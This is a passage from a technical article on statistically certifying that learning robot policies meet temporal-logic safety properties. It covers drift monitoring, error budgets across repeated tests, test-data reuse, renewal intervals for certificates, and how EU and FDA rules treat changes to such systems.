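But a certified margin can't be used indefinitely. The test shows only that the risk was below the stated probability at some point during the test. Trakas and colleagues therefore test at a stricter level than they need, for example 0.25 instead of 0.30, and keep the difference as a buffer. They calculate how much the risk may have grown since then from the change in the robot's state and action and an assumed limit on the drift. If this increase exceeds the buffer, the robot needs a newer certificate or must return to the fallback. They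 start new tests at regular intervals and divide the total error probability among them.

In a simulated maze, the best version roughly halved the average margin and reduced the travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The risk never exceeded 0.30 in 200 runs. A method that controls only the long-run average of the shortfalls was about as fast, but its risk exceeded 0.30 at some point in 65.5% of runs.

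The guarantee is still far too weak for a temporal property such as "always safe for 100 steps". With a permitted risk of 0.30 per step and an error probability of 0.20, the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 1 five steps after the first possible certification. The bound is pessimistic, since missing the minimum once doesn't necessarily make the robot unsafe. But testing for a useful bound would be slow, because certifying a margin at a risk of 0.0005 per step would take about 6,000 steps without an excessive shortfall.

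### Model mismatch, certificate violation or counted failures

The third and simplest possible signal is the number of runs that violate the property. Suppose the hill robot must arrive within 2,000 steps with probability at least 0.95. With the best possible bets, a certificate monitor typically raises an alarm during the first run, about 430 steps after the robot reaches the hill. Counting late arrivals takes about three runs, or 6,000 steps, to raise one, even though more than half of the runs now fail. If the hill made only 10% of runs late, the best bet on late arrivals would need about 145 runs.

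A model monitor would be exactly as fast as the certificate monitor here, because both bet on whether the robot slips. In larger systems, either may be faster. A model monitor can bet on more outcomes, such as a sideways drift that doesn't affect the distance to the target, but it also has more to estimate when the change is unknown.

| | Model mismatch | Certificate violation | Counted failures |
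|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Short for large changes in states the robot often visits | Short if the certificate's value responds before a failure | Long if failures are rare; unlimited for "eventually" without a deadline |
| Alarms over harmless drift | Any change that the model doesn't allow, including improvements | Any change that breaks the certificate's condition, even if the property still holds | Only chance alarms, if the test uses the required probability |
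| What silence supports | Weak evidence that the model fits the states visited | Weak evidence that the condition holds in the states visited | A lower bound on the satisfaction probability, if nothing has changed |

Counting failures is slow, but it is the only one of these signals that provides a guarantee directly from a run of successes. As the first section showed, 59 successful runs in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.95. This holds even if the model and the certificate are both wrong, but it requires independent runs of the same policy in an unchanged environment. A thousand steps without an alarm from a certificate monitor do not provide such a bound.

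A team could therefore track both certificate alarms and failures. An alarm is a good reason for caution because it can precede the first failure, while the failure count shows whether the property still holds often enough. Many alarms without any failures, as in the disturbed oscillator, suggest that the problem lies more with the certificate than with the robot.

### What to do after an alarm

The quickest response is to fall back on something simpler, such as the arm's protective stop. This works only if the robot can stop safely, which a drone in flight can't. A slower certified policy can take over instead, but its certificate must cover the state in which the switch happens. If its safety proof uses a barrier function whose value in that state is already 0.2, the certificate guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.8. A late alarm can therefore leave the robot with a much weaker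 guarantee, even if the fallback works perfectly.

Restricting operation is less drastic. The robot can return to its larger safety margin, as in the maze, or avoid the region that caused the alarm. If the monitor stores each score with its state, the operator can find that region by looking at where the positive scores came from. The hill robot's operator could send it around the hill and keep the original certificate if the rest of the floor hasn't changed and the detour meets the same condition.

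If the drift is harmless, the team can refine the certificate and leave the policy alone. For the hill robot, lowering the required decrease from 0.005 to 0.003 restores the proof of arrival, but raises the certified limit on the average travel time from 1,800 to 3,000 steps. The alarm alone doesn't justify this change, because it is only evidence that progress is below 0.005 somewhere. The team needs to show that progress is at least 0.003 everywhere, either with a new measurement of the slope or with a test like that of Trakas and colleagues, which starts by assuming that the weaker condition fails.

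Retraining is the most powerful response and the hardest to certify. For the system that had been unsafe in 43% of runs, Cao and colleagues retrained both the barrier and the policy, which cut unsafe runs to 0.04% and stopped the alarms. For the oscillator, they retrained only the barrier, which stopped the alarms without changing the system's behaviour. Like the repaired controllers of Yu and colleagues, the new barriers have not been proved correct, and the absence of alarms does not prove that they are.

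## What goes wrong when many successive policies are certified by testing?

Developers can always use fresh test runs to certify a retrained policy statistically, even if no part of the old proof still holds. But a policy that keeps learning needs repeated tests, and each has some chance of passing a version that fails the requirement, so the risk of a wrong certificate grows with the number of tests. It grows further if developers use the same tests to choose updates and certify them, or compare each version only with the previous one.

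### How false certificates add up

Suppose a team tests 50 policies, using fresh runs and 95% confidence each time, and none of them meets the requirement. Each policy still has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice, updates are rarely all bad. If only five of the 50 don't meet the requirement, the chance that at least one of those five passes is at most about 23%, but the team doesn't know how many bad policies there are.

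The union bound gives a simple remedy. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the errors depend on each other. A team that plans 50 tests can therefore allow each an error probability of 0.001 and keep the total at 0.05. If it doesn't know how many updates will follow, it can give the k-th test

δ_k = 6δ/(π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, these shares add up to δ however long the updates continue.

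The number of extra runs is moderate because the Hoeffding run count grows only with ln(1/δ_k). For a sampling error of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a single test that used all of δ would need 3,745 runs. When δ is divided among successive tests, the first needs 4,367 runs, the 50th needs 14,147 (3.8 times the single-test count), and the 1,000th needs 21,637. Halving δ_k with each test would also keep the total within δ, but the 50th test would then need about 47,000 runs.

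If each test uses fresh runs, the developer may use all earlier results to design the next policy. The new runs are independent of those results, so the k-th test still passes an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ_k, whatever the earlier results were.

### Testing on the same scenarios again

This argument fails if the team keeps a fixed set of test scenarios, each with its own starting state and random seed. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 such scenarios, and its true satisfaction probability is also 0.90. The developer then patches the policy for exactly the ten starting states where it failed. The robot now succeeds in all 100 scenarios. If these were fresh runs, they would support a satisfaction probability of at least 0.97, but the robot behaves the same as before everywhere else. Keeping every change that raises the test score has the same effect more slowly, even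 if nobody is trying to cheat.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, study this problem for medical prediction models, where new test data are expensive. Their first measure is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. Each answer then leads to one of two next versions, so the possible versions form a tree. With T tests, the tree contains 2^T − 1 versions, and a union bound over all of them covers whichever path the developer takes.

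For 50 tests, a union bound over this tree requires about 47,000 scenarios, with the same sampling error and δ as before. Fifty fresh tests on the schedule above would use about 590,000. For policies, reuse saves scenarios but not runs, because each version has to act in every scenario, which makes about 2.4 million runs in total. Fresh scenarios are therefore the better choice if a team's simulator can generate them easily. Reuse makes more sense if scenarios are scarce, for example because they reproduce real near-accidents.

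The second measure is to recycle the error budget. Say a team plans ten tests with a share of 0.005 each. If the first version passes, its share goes to the second test, which may now use 0.01. This keeps the probability of making at least one error within the budget. If the first version was acceptable, passing it was no error, so its share is still available. If it wasn't, the team has already made an error, and later errors don't change the probability of making at least one. The same rule works with fresh runs.

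Feng and colleagues also propose two refinements. One accounts for the similarity between successive versions, which tends to make their test results right or wrong together. In the other, the developer writes down in advance an exact procedure that would produce updates without using any test results. The closer the actual updates stay to these hypothetical ones, the smaller the correction.

The first experiment simulated a developer who tries to exploit a test set of 100 observations. The initial model was already the best possible, so all 50 modifications were unacceptable. When each was tested at an error level of 0.1 without correction, at least one was approved in 75% of simulations. By the end, these tests indicated that the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had improved by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025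 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the error rate within 10%.

In a second simulation, the developer retrained on new data and most updates were improvements. With 800 test observations and 15 tests, the plain union bound approved two updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the two refinements raised it to 5 and 5.5. The procedures ranked in the same order, but with smaller differences, on intensive-care records, where the model predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure. All these guarantees assume that the test cases are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used, so an old test set no longer supports them when that population changes.

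### When each version only has to match the last

A policy can get steadily worse over a sequence of updates even if no test makes an error. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, ten correct approvals can take a policy from 0.95 to 0.85. A smaller error budget doesn't help, because the rule allows each of these approvals.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for medical software that classifies patients. The study doesn't cover temporal logic or policies that act over time, but its approval rules could be applied to any sequence of updates.

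They measure sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). An update is acceptable compared with an older version if neither measure is more than five points worse and at least one is better. In one simulation, each proposed version gains 1.25 points on one measure and loses 2.5 on the other, and the two measures take turns, so two such updates together make both worse. In another, versions improve at first and then alternate between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions, and the counts include the initial version:

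| A version is approved if it is acceptable compared with | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: versions approved | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 1.0 | 0.788 | 1.0 | 0.697 |
| The first version | 2.2 | 0.779 | 43.4 | 0.749 |
| The latest approved version | 9.9 | 0.715 | 3.7 | 0.801 |
| Every approved version, within an error budget | 2.0 | 0.778 | 2.9 | 0.799 |

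Comparing each new version with the latest one let the software lose seven points in the steady decline. Comparing with the first version prevented that but did badly in the second simulation, because it let the software lose what it had gained since the start. The latest-version rule did well there, presumably because it requires an improvement on one measure, which rejects a version that declines on both.

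The last rule was close to the best in both simulations. It compares a new version with all approved ones, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the version's full error share, because an unacceptable version is wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the probability of that is at most that share. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points, instead of over the software's whole life. A test's share becomes available again once the test leaves the window, so the budget never runs out, but bad approvals can still accumulate over many windows.

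Such caution delays good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.753 under the cautious rule and 0.771 under the latest-version rule, although both ended at about 0.80. Drift was a bigger problem. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the cautious rule ended at a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that procedures of this kind control errors only if all the data come from the same distribution.

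A temporal-logic certificate with a fixed requirement avoids bio-creep, since every version has to reach 0.95 on its own. The decline can return if a team renews certificates by comparing each version with the last. Suppose the team shows that each of ten updates changes the satisfaction probability by at most 0.01. The tenth version can then be certified only at the original value minus 0.10. Even if the team tests every version afresh, the probability can slide from 0.99 towards 0.95, so the certificates remain true but the margin that protected them against drift disappears.

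### Judging a new policy by old runs

Fresh runs are expensive on real robots, so it is tempting to use the old policy's runs to evaluate the new one. This is possible if the old policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities. Some of its runs would be more likely under the new policy and others less likely, and importance weighting corrects for this. Each run gets the weight

w = product over all steps of (new probability of the chosen action / old probability of the chosen action).

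The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, as they did in the policy-ratio bound. The average of w over all runs, counting violating runs as 0, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's satisfaction probability. The weights have an expected value of 1, a special case of a result that Polson and colleagues prove for products of likelihood ratios.

However, a few runs with large weights can dominate the estimate. A common rule of thumb estimates how many fresh runs the old runs are worth by dividing their number by the average of w². If the squared ratio averages 1.01 at every step, w² averages 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.70 over 100 steps, and 10,000 old runs count as about 3,700. At 1.05, they count as only about 76. Small policy changes are enough to produce these averages. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the squared ratio averages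 1.01 when the new policy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time, and about 1.05 when it chooses them 61% and 39% of the time. Long runs are the main problem, since 10,000 runs with 21 decisions each would still count as about 3,600 at 1.05.

This rule describes only the typical error, so it doesn't give a certificate. Hoeffding's inequality can give one, but it needs a limit on the largest possible weight. If no action's probability grows by more than 1%, a 100-step run's weight is at most 2.70, and the 10,000 runs give the same error bound as about 1,370 fresh ones.

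The weights can also look fine when they aren't. Suppose one action makes the robot unsafe, and the old policy chose it one step in a million on average, while the new one chooses it one step in a thousand. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 old runs of 100 steps never contain this action. All their weights are then 0.905, so a calculation based on the observed weights suggests that the old runs are as good as 10,000 fresh ones. The true average of w² is about 10³⁰. The one visible warning is that the weights average 0.905 instead of 1, because the old runs don't include the unsafe action, which occurs in about 9.5% of the new policy's runs.

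If the policies are deterministic, weighting cannot be used wherever the new policy acts differently, but some old runs remain useful. A run that never reaches a state where the two policies choose different actions has the same probability under both. The share of old runs that satisfy the property and never reach such a state therefore estimates a lower bound on the new satisfaction probability. For example, suppose the 100-step robot stayed safe in 9,512 of 10,000 runs, and its new policy differs only on the loading ramp. If 95 of the safe runs crossed the ramp, the other 9,417 give a lower bound of about 0.94, minus an allowance for sampling error.

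Both methods correct only for a change of policy. If the floor has worn down since the runs were recorded, weights based on action probabilities cannot correct for the difference. The new policy must also be independent of the runs used to evaluate it. Training on those runs causes the same problem as reusing scenarios, so the team should set some runs aside before training.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

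A full test wastes runs on versions that are very good or very bad, but deciding whether to continue after looking at the results can invalidate the test. As the first section showed, 59 successes in a row certify a success probability of 0.95 at 95% confidence. One failure in 93 runs or two in 124 would also do so, if the team had fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose instead that the team starts with 59 runs, extends the test to 93 if the policy doesn't pass, and then to 124 if it still doesn't. A policy with a success probability just below 0.95 then passes at one of these points with probability 9.3% instead of 5%.

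The error keeps growing if the team continues. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that standard intervals such as Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson's will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point if they are recomputed after every observation. They found intervals misused in this way in most earlier work on learning the value of a Markov decision process from samples, including the interval-learning method of Suilen and colleagues.

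A confidence sequence gives an interval after each observation, and the stated confidence applies to all the intervals being correct at once. One way to construct it is to divide the allowed error probability δ among successive looks at the data, for instance by giving the i-th look 6δ/(π²i²). Another uses the betting tests from the section on monitoring. For each possible value of the satisfaction probability, a gambler bets that the value is wrong, and the interval keeps the values for which the gambler has not yet multiplied their starting money by 1/δ.

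For example, the bet from the safety-margin test, which pays 1.05 for a success and 0.55 for a failure, can also test whether a policy's success probability exceeds 0.90. With a threshold of 20, a policy at or below 0.90 has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 100-step robot, at 0.951, passes after about 175 runs on average, or about 71 if new tyres have raised its success probability to 0.990. A second bet, which pays 0.9 for a success and 1.9 for a failure, can reject bad versions, and it rejects a policy at 0.80 after about 68 runs. Versions close to 0.90 take far longer to test. At 0.905, even the best bet would need about 21,000 runs, so a team also needs to set a maximum number of runs, after which it leaves an undecided version uncertified.

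Early stopping can be combined with an error budget. If the robot were the 50th version, its test would have to reach a wealth of about 82,000 instead of 20. That would take about 660 runs on average, again 3.8 times as many as reaching 20.

Robotics researchers already use sequential tests to compare policies on task scores, though not on temporal properties. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) that such comparisons typically rest on 10 to 60 trials per policy. Their test decides which of two policies succeeds more often and needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to scores other than success and failure.

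*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks many policies under a single error level. Ten policies require 45 pairwise comparisons, so the method reuses the error share of each decided comparison for those that remain, and it chooses which policy to run next. It can also start from a simulator's ranking. If that ranking is wrong, the method needs more trials, but its error guarantee still holds. In the paper's experiments, this approach took up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with guarantees. One could count a run as a success if it satisfies a temporal property with a deadline. The ranking would then show which policy satisfies the property most often, but even the best of ten policies may satisfy it with probability below 0.95.

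### One error budget for every policy

Kueffner and colleagues address temporal properties more directly. They study properties of the form "eventually at the goal", without a deadline, in an environment where the possible transitions are known but their probabilities aren't. Their method keeps a confidence sequence for every action in every state, computes lower and upper bounds on the maximum probability of reaching the goal, and stops when the bounds are close enough. It directs new samples to the actions that currently look best.

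In a comparison of 20 methods on standard test models, the earlier sound method, from 2019, needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the best new method needed 1.3 times as many. The new method directly bounds the average value of the next state, which is all the calculation uses, instead of bounding each transition probability separately. The models were of moderate size, and each run was limited to two minutes.

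This approach also prevents errors from accumulating across policies, although the paper doesn't present it as a solution to that problem. The confidence sequences describe the environment, not a policy, so if all of them are correct, every worst-case satisfaction probability computed from them is correct too, whichever policy it concerns. A single 5% error budget therefore covers every policy, even if the developer has studied all the data before choosing each one. The guarantee also holds for a new policy that takes rarely tried actions, but the policy's certified probability is low because the intervals for those actions are still wide.

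The error budget must instead cover every action in every state. With 10,000 state-action pairs, each gets an error probability of 0.000005, which raises the number of samples Hoeffding's inequality requires to about four times that of a single test. The larger drawback is that each pair needs enough data of its own, and the calculation uses the worst case for all pairs at once. For the single heavy door in the earlier example, certifying 0.95 from Hoeffding intervals took about 22,000 attempts. The method also needs a finite model of the environment, and its intervals are valid only if the transition probabilities stay constant. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

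## How often must a guarantee be renewed?

The statistical tests in the previous section certify a policy in the environment that produced the runs. If that environment drifts, the certificate can become false even if the tests were done correctly and the policy hasn't changed. How long it stays true depends on its margin, its horizon and the speed of the drift.

### A maximum age

Suppose that no next-state distribution moves by more than ρ per day in total variation distance. After d days it has moved by at most dρ, so by the coupling bound the satisfaction probability has fallen by at most Hdρ. The certificate is still true if this is no more than its margin, which gives

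maximum age = margin / (H × ρ).

With H = 100 and ρ = 0.00001, the guarantee can lose 0.001 per day, so a margin of 0.02 lasts 20 days. These are the maximum ages for the 100-step robot, whose satisfaction probability is 0.951:

| Largest daily change, ρ | Requirement 0.90 | Requirement 0.931 | Requirement 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 512 days | 200 days | 12 days |
| 0.00001 | 51 days | 20 days | 29 hours |
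| 0.0001 | 5 days | 2 days | 3 hours |

A tenfold error in ρ causes a tenfold error in the age at which a guarantee must be renewed. A longer horizon shortens that age. With a margin of 0.02 and ρ = 0.00001, a guarantee over 1,000 steps lasts only two days.

The formula is slightly cautious for this robot. If the robot's risk per step rises from 0.0005 by 0.00001 every day, the satisfaction probability stays above 0.931 for 21 days, while the formula gives 20. Like the coupling bound, the formula is far too cautious if only rarely visited places can change. If only the loading ramp wears, the total loss can't exceed 0.01, because that is the share of runs that cross the ramp. A certificate with a margin of 0.02 therefore never expires while the policy stays the same.

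The formula also assumes that every day's change increases the risk. If the risk instead rises or falls by 0.00001 each day with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and the loss has only about a 5% chance of reaching 0.02 within the first 100 days. But an operator needs a good reason to assume the changes will cancel, and wear doesn't usually reverse itself.

Renewing a certificate doesn't repair the floor. If the drift is as harmful as the formula allows, a robot with a requirement of 0.90 has used up about half its margin after 25 days, and a new certificate issued then lasts only another 26 days. No schedule can keep the satisfaction probability above 0.90 forever under such drift, but a good one can give the operator enough warning to replace the floor or change the policy before the requirement fails.

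### Where a limit on drift could come from

In *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Ornik and Topcu (2019) suggest that such limits may come from studying what causes the changes, such as wind or temperature on a long rover mission. For the delivery robot, engineers could run a wear test on a floor sample and measure how the slip rate rises with use.

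Deployment data can also be used to estimate ρ, but it is hard to measure. Suppose the robot makes 500 runs a day, or about 50,000 steps. At a risk of 0.0005 per step, it becomes unsafe about 25 times a day, give or take 5. That uncertainty is as large as the effect of ten days of drift at ρ = 0.00001 per day. After 100 days of such drift, the daily count would be about 75, and the increase of 50 would have a standard error of about 10. Estimating the drift rate to within about 20% therefore takes 100 days, during which the robot becomes unsafe many times. The estimate is also an average of past drift, and the formula requires a limit on future drift.

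Total variation distance is also a poor measure for robots with continuous positions, because a tiny shift in where the robot ends up can count as a complete change. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) points to an alternative by giving each run a number that is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. The size of the number shows by how much. A disturbance of 0.1 can turn a run into a violation if its value is near 0, but not if its value is 100. The satisfaction probability is therefore stable if few runs have values near 0.

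For example, suppose the property is "never touch the wall" and the number is the smallest distance to the wall during the run. If wear shifts the robot's path by at most 1 millimetre per day, then after 20 days only runs that used to come within 20 millimetres of the wall can now touch it. If 50 of 10,000 recorded runs came that close, the loss is at most about 0.005, plus an allowance for sampling error. Engineers still have to establish the 1-millimetre limit, but they can measure millimetres much more easily than probabilities of one in 100,000.

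### How much old data to use

A team that renews a certificate using deployment runs has to decide how far back to go. Using more runs reduces sampling error, but the older ones may come from an environment that no longer exists.

Suppose the robot makes 500 runs a day and the team uses the last w days. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need the runs to have equal success probabilities, so it still bounds the sampling error in the average over those days. At 95% one-sided confidence, that error is

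√(ln 20 / (2 × 500w)) = 0.0547/√w.

The runs are on average w/2 days old. With Hρ = 0.001, today's satisfaction probability may therefore be lower than the average over the window by 0.0005w. The total error bound is

0.0547/√w + 0.0005w.

The total is smallest at w = 14.4 days, about 0.022, with 0.0144 from sampling and 0.0072 from drift. A window of 5 days gives 0.027, and one of 60 days gives 0.037. Any window from about 9 to 23 days keeps the total below 0.023, so missing the optimum slightly does little harm.

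In general, the best window is proportional to 1/(Hρ)^(2/3), and the smallest error bound is proportional to (Hρ)^(1/3). If the environment drifts eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length, or 3.6 days, and the error bound doubles to 0.043. Collecting more runs per day also shortens the best window, because the team needs old runs less. A tighter confidence interval shortens it too. With Clopper–Pearson and the original drift rate, the best window is about 6 days and the error bound is about 0.01.

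Dropping a run completely on its fifteenth day gives nearly as tight a Hoeffding error bound as reducing its weight gradually. The bound is 0.0216 with the cutoff and 0.0208 with weights that fall steadily to zero over 21 days.

If the team has to pay for separate test runs, it can do them all on one day, and the question is how many to do each time. A larger test leaves more of the margin for drift, so the certificate lasts longer. Let M be the difference between the true satisfaction probability and the requirement. The cheapest plan, in runs per day, spends two thirds of M on sampling error and one third on drift. For the robot with a requirement of 0.90, M is 0.051, so the team needs about 1,285 runs every 17 days, or 75 a day. With a requirement of 0.95, it would need over two million runs every ten hours, which is impossible for a real robot. The only remedies are a better policy, a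 lower requirement or a smaller ρ. (These figures also ignore the error budget for repeated tests, which raises the number of runs further.)

### Abrupt changes and proof tests

Abrupt changes are harder to handle than gradual drift. Suppose the floor stays the same for months, until a cleaner applies a new polish and the certificate becomes false overnight. If harmful changes like this happen once every 200 days on average, and the team can find them only through a check it runs every 20 days, each goes unnoticed for about ten days. The robot therefore runs on a false certificate about 5% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the team has to check every four days.

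Engineers who look after protective equipment have long used the same calculation. A shutdown valve that has stuck open gives no sign of it until somebody needs it closed, so operators test such devices at regular intervals. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, calls these proof tests. For a single device, the standard approximation is

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2,

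where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nothing else reveals and T is the interval between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year, the result is 0.0044. That falls between 0.001 and 0.01, the range for the second of the standard's four safety levels.

The comparison has limits. Manufacturers can estimate λ for a valve from thousands of similar valves, but there may be no comparable record of changes to one building's floor. IEC 61508 uses such failure rates only for random hardware failures and deals with design and software errors through rules for the development process. A robot with a false certificate may also still be fairly safe, whereas a stuck valve is useless. If every harmful change doubled the 100-step robot's risk, its satisfaction probability would be 0.905 for 5% of the time and 0.951 for the rest, which averages 0.949.

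This suggests choosing the interval by cost. Let a check cost c and let each day on a false certificate cost h. Checks cost c/T per day and false certificates about hλT/2, so the cheapest interval is

T = √(2c / (λh)).

With λ = 1/200 per day, the best interval between checks is 20 days if a check costs as much as one day of relying on a false certificate. If a check costs four times as much, the best interval only doubles, to 40 days.

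Proof tests can also miss harmful changes. If each test detects one with probability 0.9, the average detection delay rises from 10 days to about 12, and the robot operates under a false certificate nearly 6% of the time.

A drift alarm works like a valve's automatic self-diagnosis, which detects some failures between proof tests. Suppose the alarm catches 80% of harmful changes after one day on average, and the rest are found at the next check, 10 days after the change on average. The average delay is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 days, and the share of time spent on a false certificate falls from 5% to 1.4%. Alternatively, the team can keep that share at 5% and check only every 92 days.

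The 80% is the weak point in this argument, because nobody can measure how well an alarm detects changes that haven't happened yet. An alarm also needs about 155 runs to detect a doubling of the 100-step robot's risk, even with the best bet. At 500 runs a day this takes less than eight hours, but at five runs a day it takes a month, so the check every 20 days would usually find the change first.

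None of this helps if changes can be arbitrarily large and nobody can limit how often they come. The environment may change just after a successful check, so the certificate may be false for almost all the time until the next one, however soon that is. Ornik and Topcu similarly point out that if the transition probabilities at different times are unrelated, a learner can't infer anything about the present from past observations. Since testing more often can't solve this problem, a team in this position needs a certificate that covers the whole range of possible environments, such as one based on wide intervals, or a protective stop that works in all of them.

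### What research on changing environments guarantees

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied bounded change for decades, but mostly to help agents earn more reward. The closest assumption to ρ comes from Szita and colleagues (2002), who limit the total variation distance between transition probabilities at successive steps.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, consider a planner that knows today's model exactly but not how it will change. They limit the change in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. If a robot ends up 1 millimetre further to the right than before, the Wasserstein distance is 1 millimetre, while the total variation distance is 1. In a finite model where any two states are at least m apart, the total variation distance is at most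 the Wasserstein distance divided by m, so a limit on the Wasserstein distance can also be used in the formula for the maximum age.

Their planner assumes that, within this limit, the environment changes in the worst possible way. The set of models it must consider grows in proportion to the time since the last known model, as does the possible loss in the age formula. The result concerns discounted reward. One could turn it into a guarantee for a property with a deadline by giving a reward of 1 at the deadline if the run has satisfied the property. However, the algorithm searches only a limited number of steps ahead and estimates the value of what comes later. For longer horizons, the value it computes can guide the choice of action but isn't a proven lower bound.

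Ornik and Topcu address the step before planning, estimating the current probabilities from a single long run. They criticise data windows because of the trade-off described above. Instead, they keep all the data and look for the sequence of probabilities that makes the observations most likely, with no probability allowed to change by more than a stated amount per step.

Suppose a robot tries a door twice, failing the first time and succeeding the second. If the success probability can change by any amount, the most likely explanation is that it rose from 0 to 1, which fits the data perfectly but doesn't help predict later attempts. If the probability can't change, the best estimate is 0.5 for both attempts. If it can change by at most 0.1, the best estimates are 0.45 for the first attempt and 0.55 for the second. In four simulated examples, including a patrol robot and a balloon in the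 wind, limiting the change this way gave smaller errors than earlier methods. But these estimates are most likely values, not lower bounds, so a model checker that used them would produce a plausible satisfaction probability with no stated confidence.

Updating the policy also takes time, during which the environment keeps changing. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a moving box and needs one second for each policy update. In ten seconds, it can interact with the environment ten times, with one update after each interaction. It can then predict well where the box is going but has hardly learned how to get there. If it interacts four times, with three updates between interactions, it learns a better policy, but bases it on a less accurate prediction of where the box is going.

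Their method chooses the training time that minimises an upper bound on dynamic regret, the total difference in reward between the policies used and the best policy at each moment. One part of this bound has the same form as the error bound for the data window above, and the best window is again inversely proportional to the drift to the power 2/3. The bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes only if the total change in the environment does too, which isn't the case for a floor that keeps wearing at the same rate.

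In simulations with three bodies, a practical version of the method had the highest average reward among five methods in 14 of 21 settings. These tests changed only the direction the agent should move. The transition probabilities, which a temporal certificate depends on, stayed the same.

Low regret can hide serious failures. Suppose each run earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies the property and 0 otherwise, and the regret over 10,000 runs is 100. The policies' average satisfaction probability is then only 0.01 below the best possible, but the robot could have been certain to fail in 100 consecutive runs. Lee and colleagues leave policies with safety guarantees to future work.

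A later paper with the same first author gives a reason to update less often. In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) alternate between updating the policy and holding it fixed. They prove that holding the policy fixed for some of the time gives a lower upper bound on dynamic regret than updating it constantly, because nobody knows exactly when the environment will change and a policy can adapt too early. Holding also earned more reward in three simulated environments.

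This helps certification, since a team can only test a policy that stays the same for long enough. But the paper measures its phases in seconds, and in an illustrative 30-second schedule, the policy is fixed for 11 seconds. A standard test of 3,745 runs takes over a week at 500 runs a day, so a pause in policy updates chosen to improve reward may be far too short to certify the policy.

The closest work on temporal logic assumes a fixed environment. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restricts a learning agent's actions so that each episode has at least a chosen probability of satisfying a time-bounded property. The method requires knowing only which transitions are sufficiently likely, so the guarantee should hold under any drift that keeps those transitions sufficiently likely. The paper lists changing environments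 as future work.

### Which changes trigger a new assessment by law

Current rules mostly require renewal when somebody changes the product. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, and under Article 43(4) the provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives the examples of a new operating system or software architecture.

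Changes to a system that goes on learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. A certified box of weights, from the earlier section on safe updates, would fit this exemption well because it fixes in advance which policies learning may produce. The Act requires the provider to explain how it will ensure continued compliance, but doesn't require a proof of this kind.

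These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 43(4) unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes substantially, and the regulation doesn't define a substantial change.

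The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

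A worn floor is not a modification of the robot, so under either system a temporal-logic certificate could become false through drift without triggering a new assessment. Both systems have other safeguards, such as monitoring after sale. Article 44 of the AI Act also limits the validity of certificates issued by independent bodies to four or five years, depending on the type of system. Such a certificate covers much more than one temporal property, but for a 100-step guarantee with a margin of 0.02 to last even four years, ρ would have to be below 0.00000014 per day.

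### Calendar dates and events

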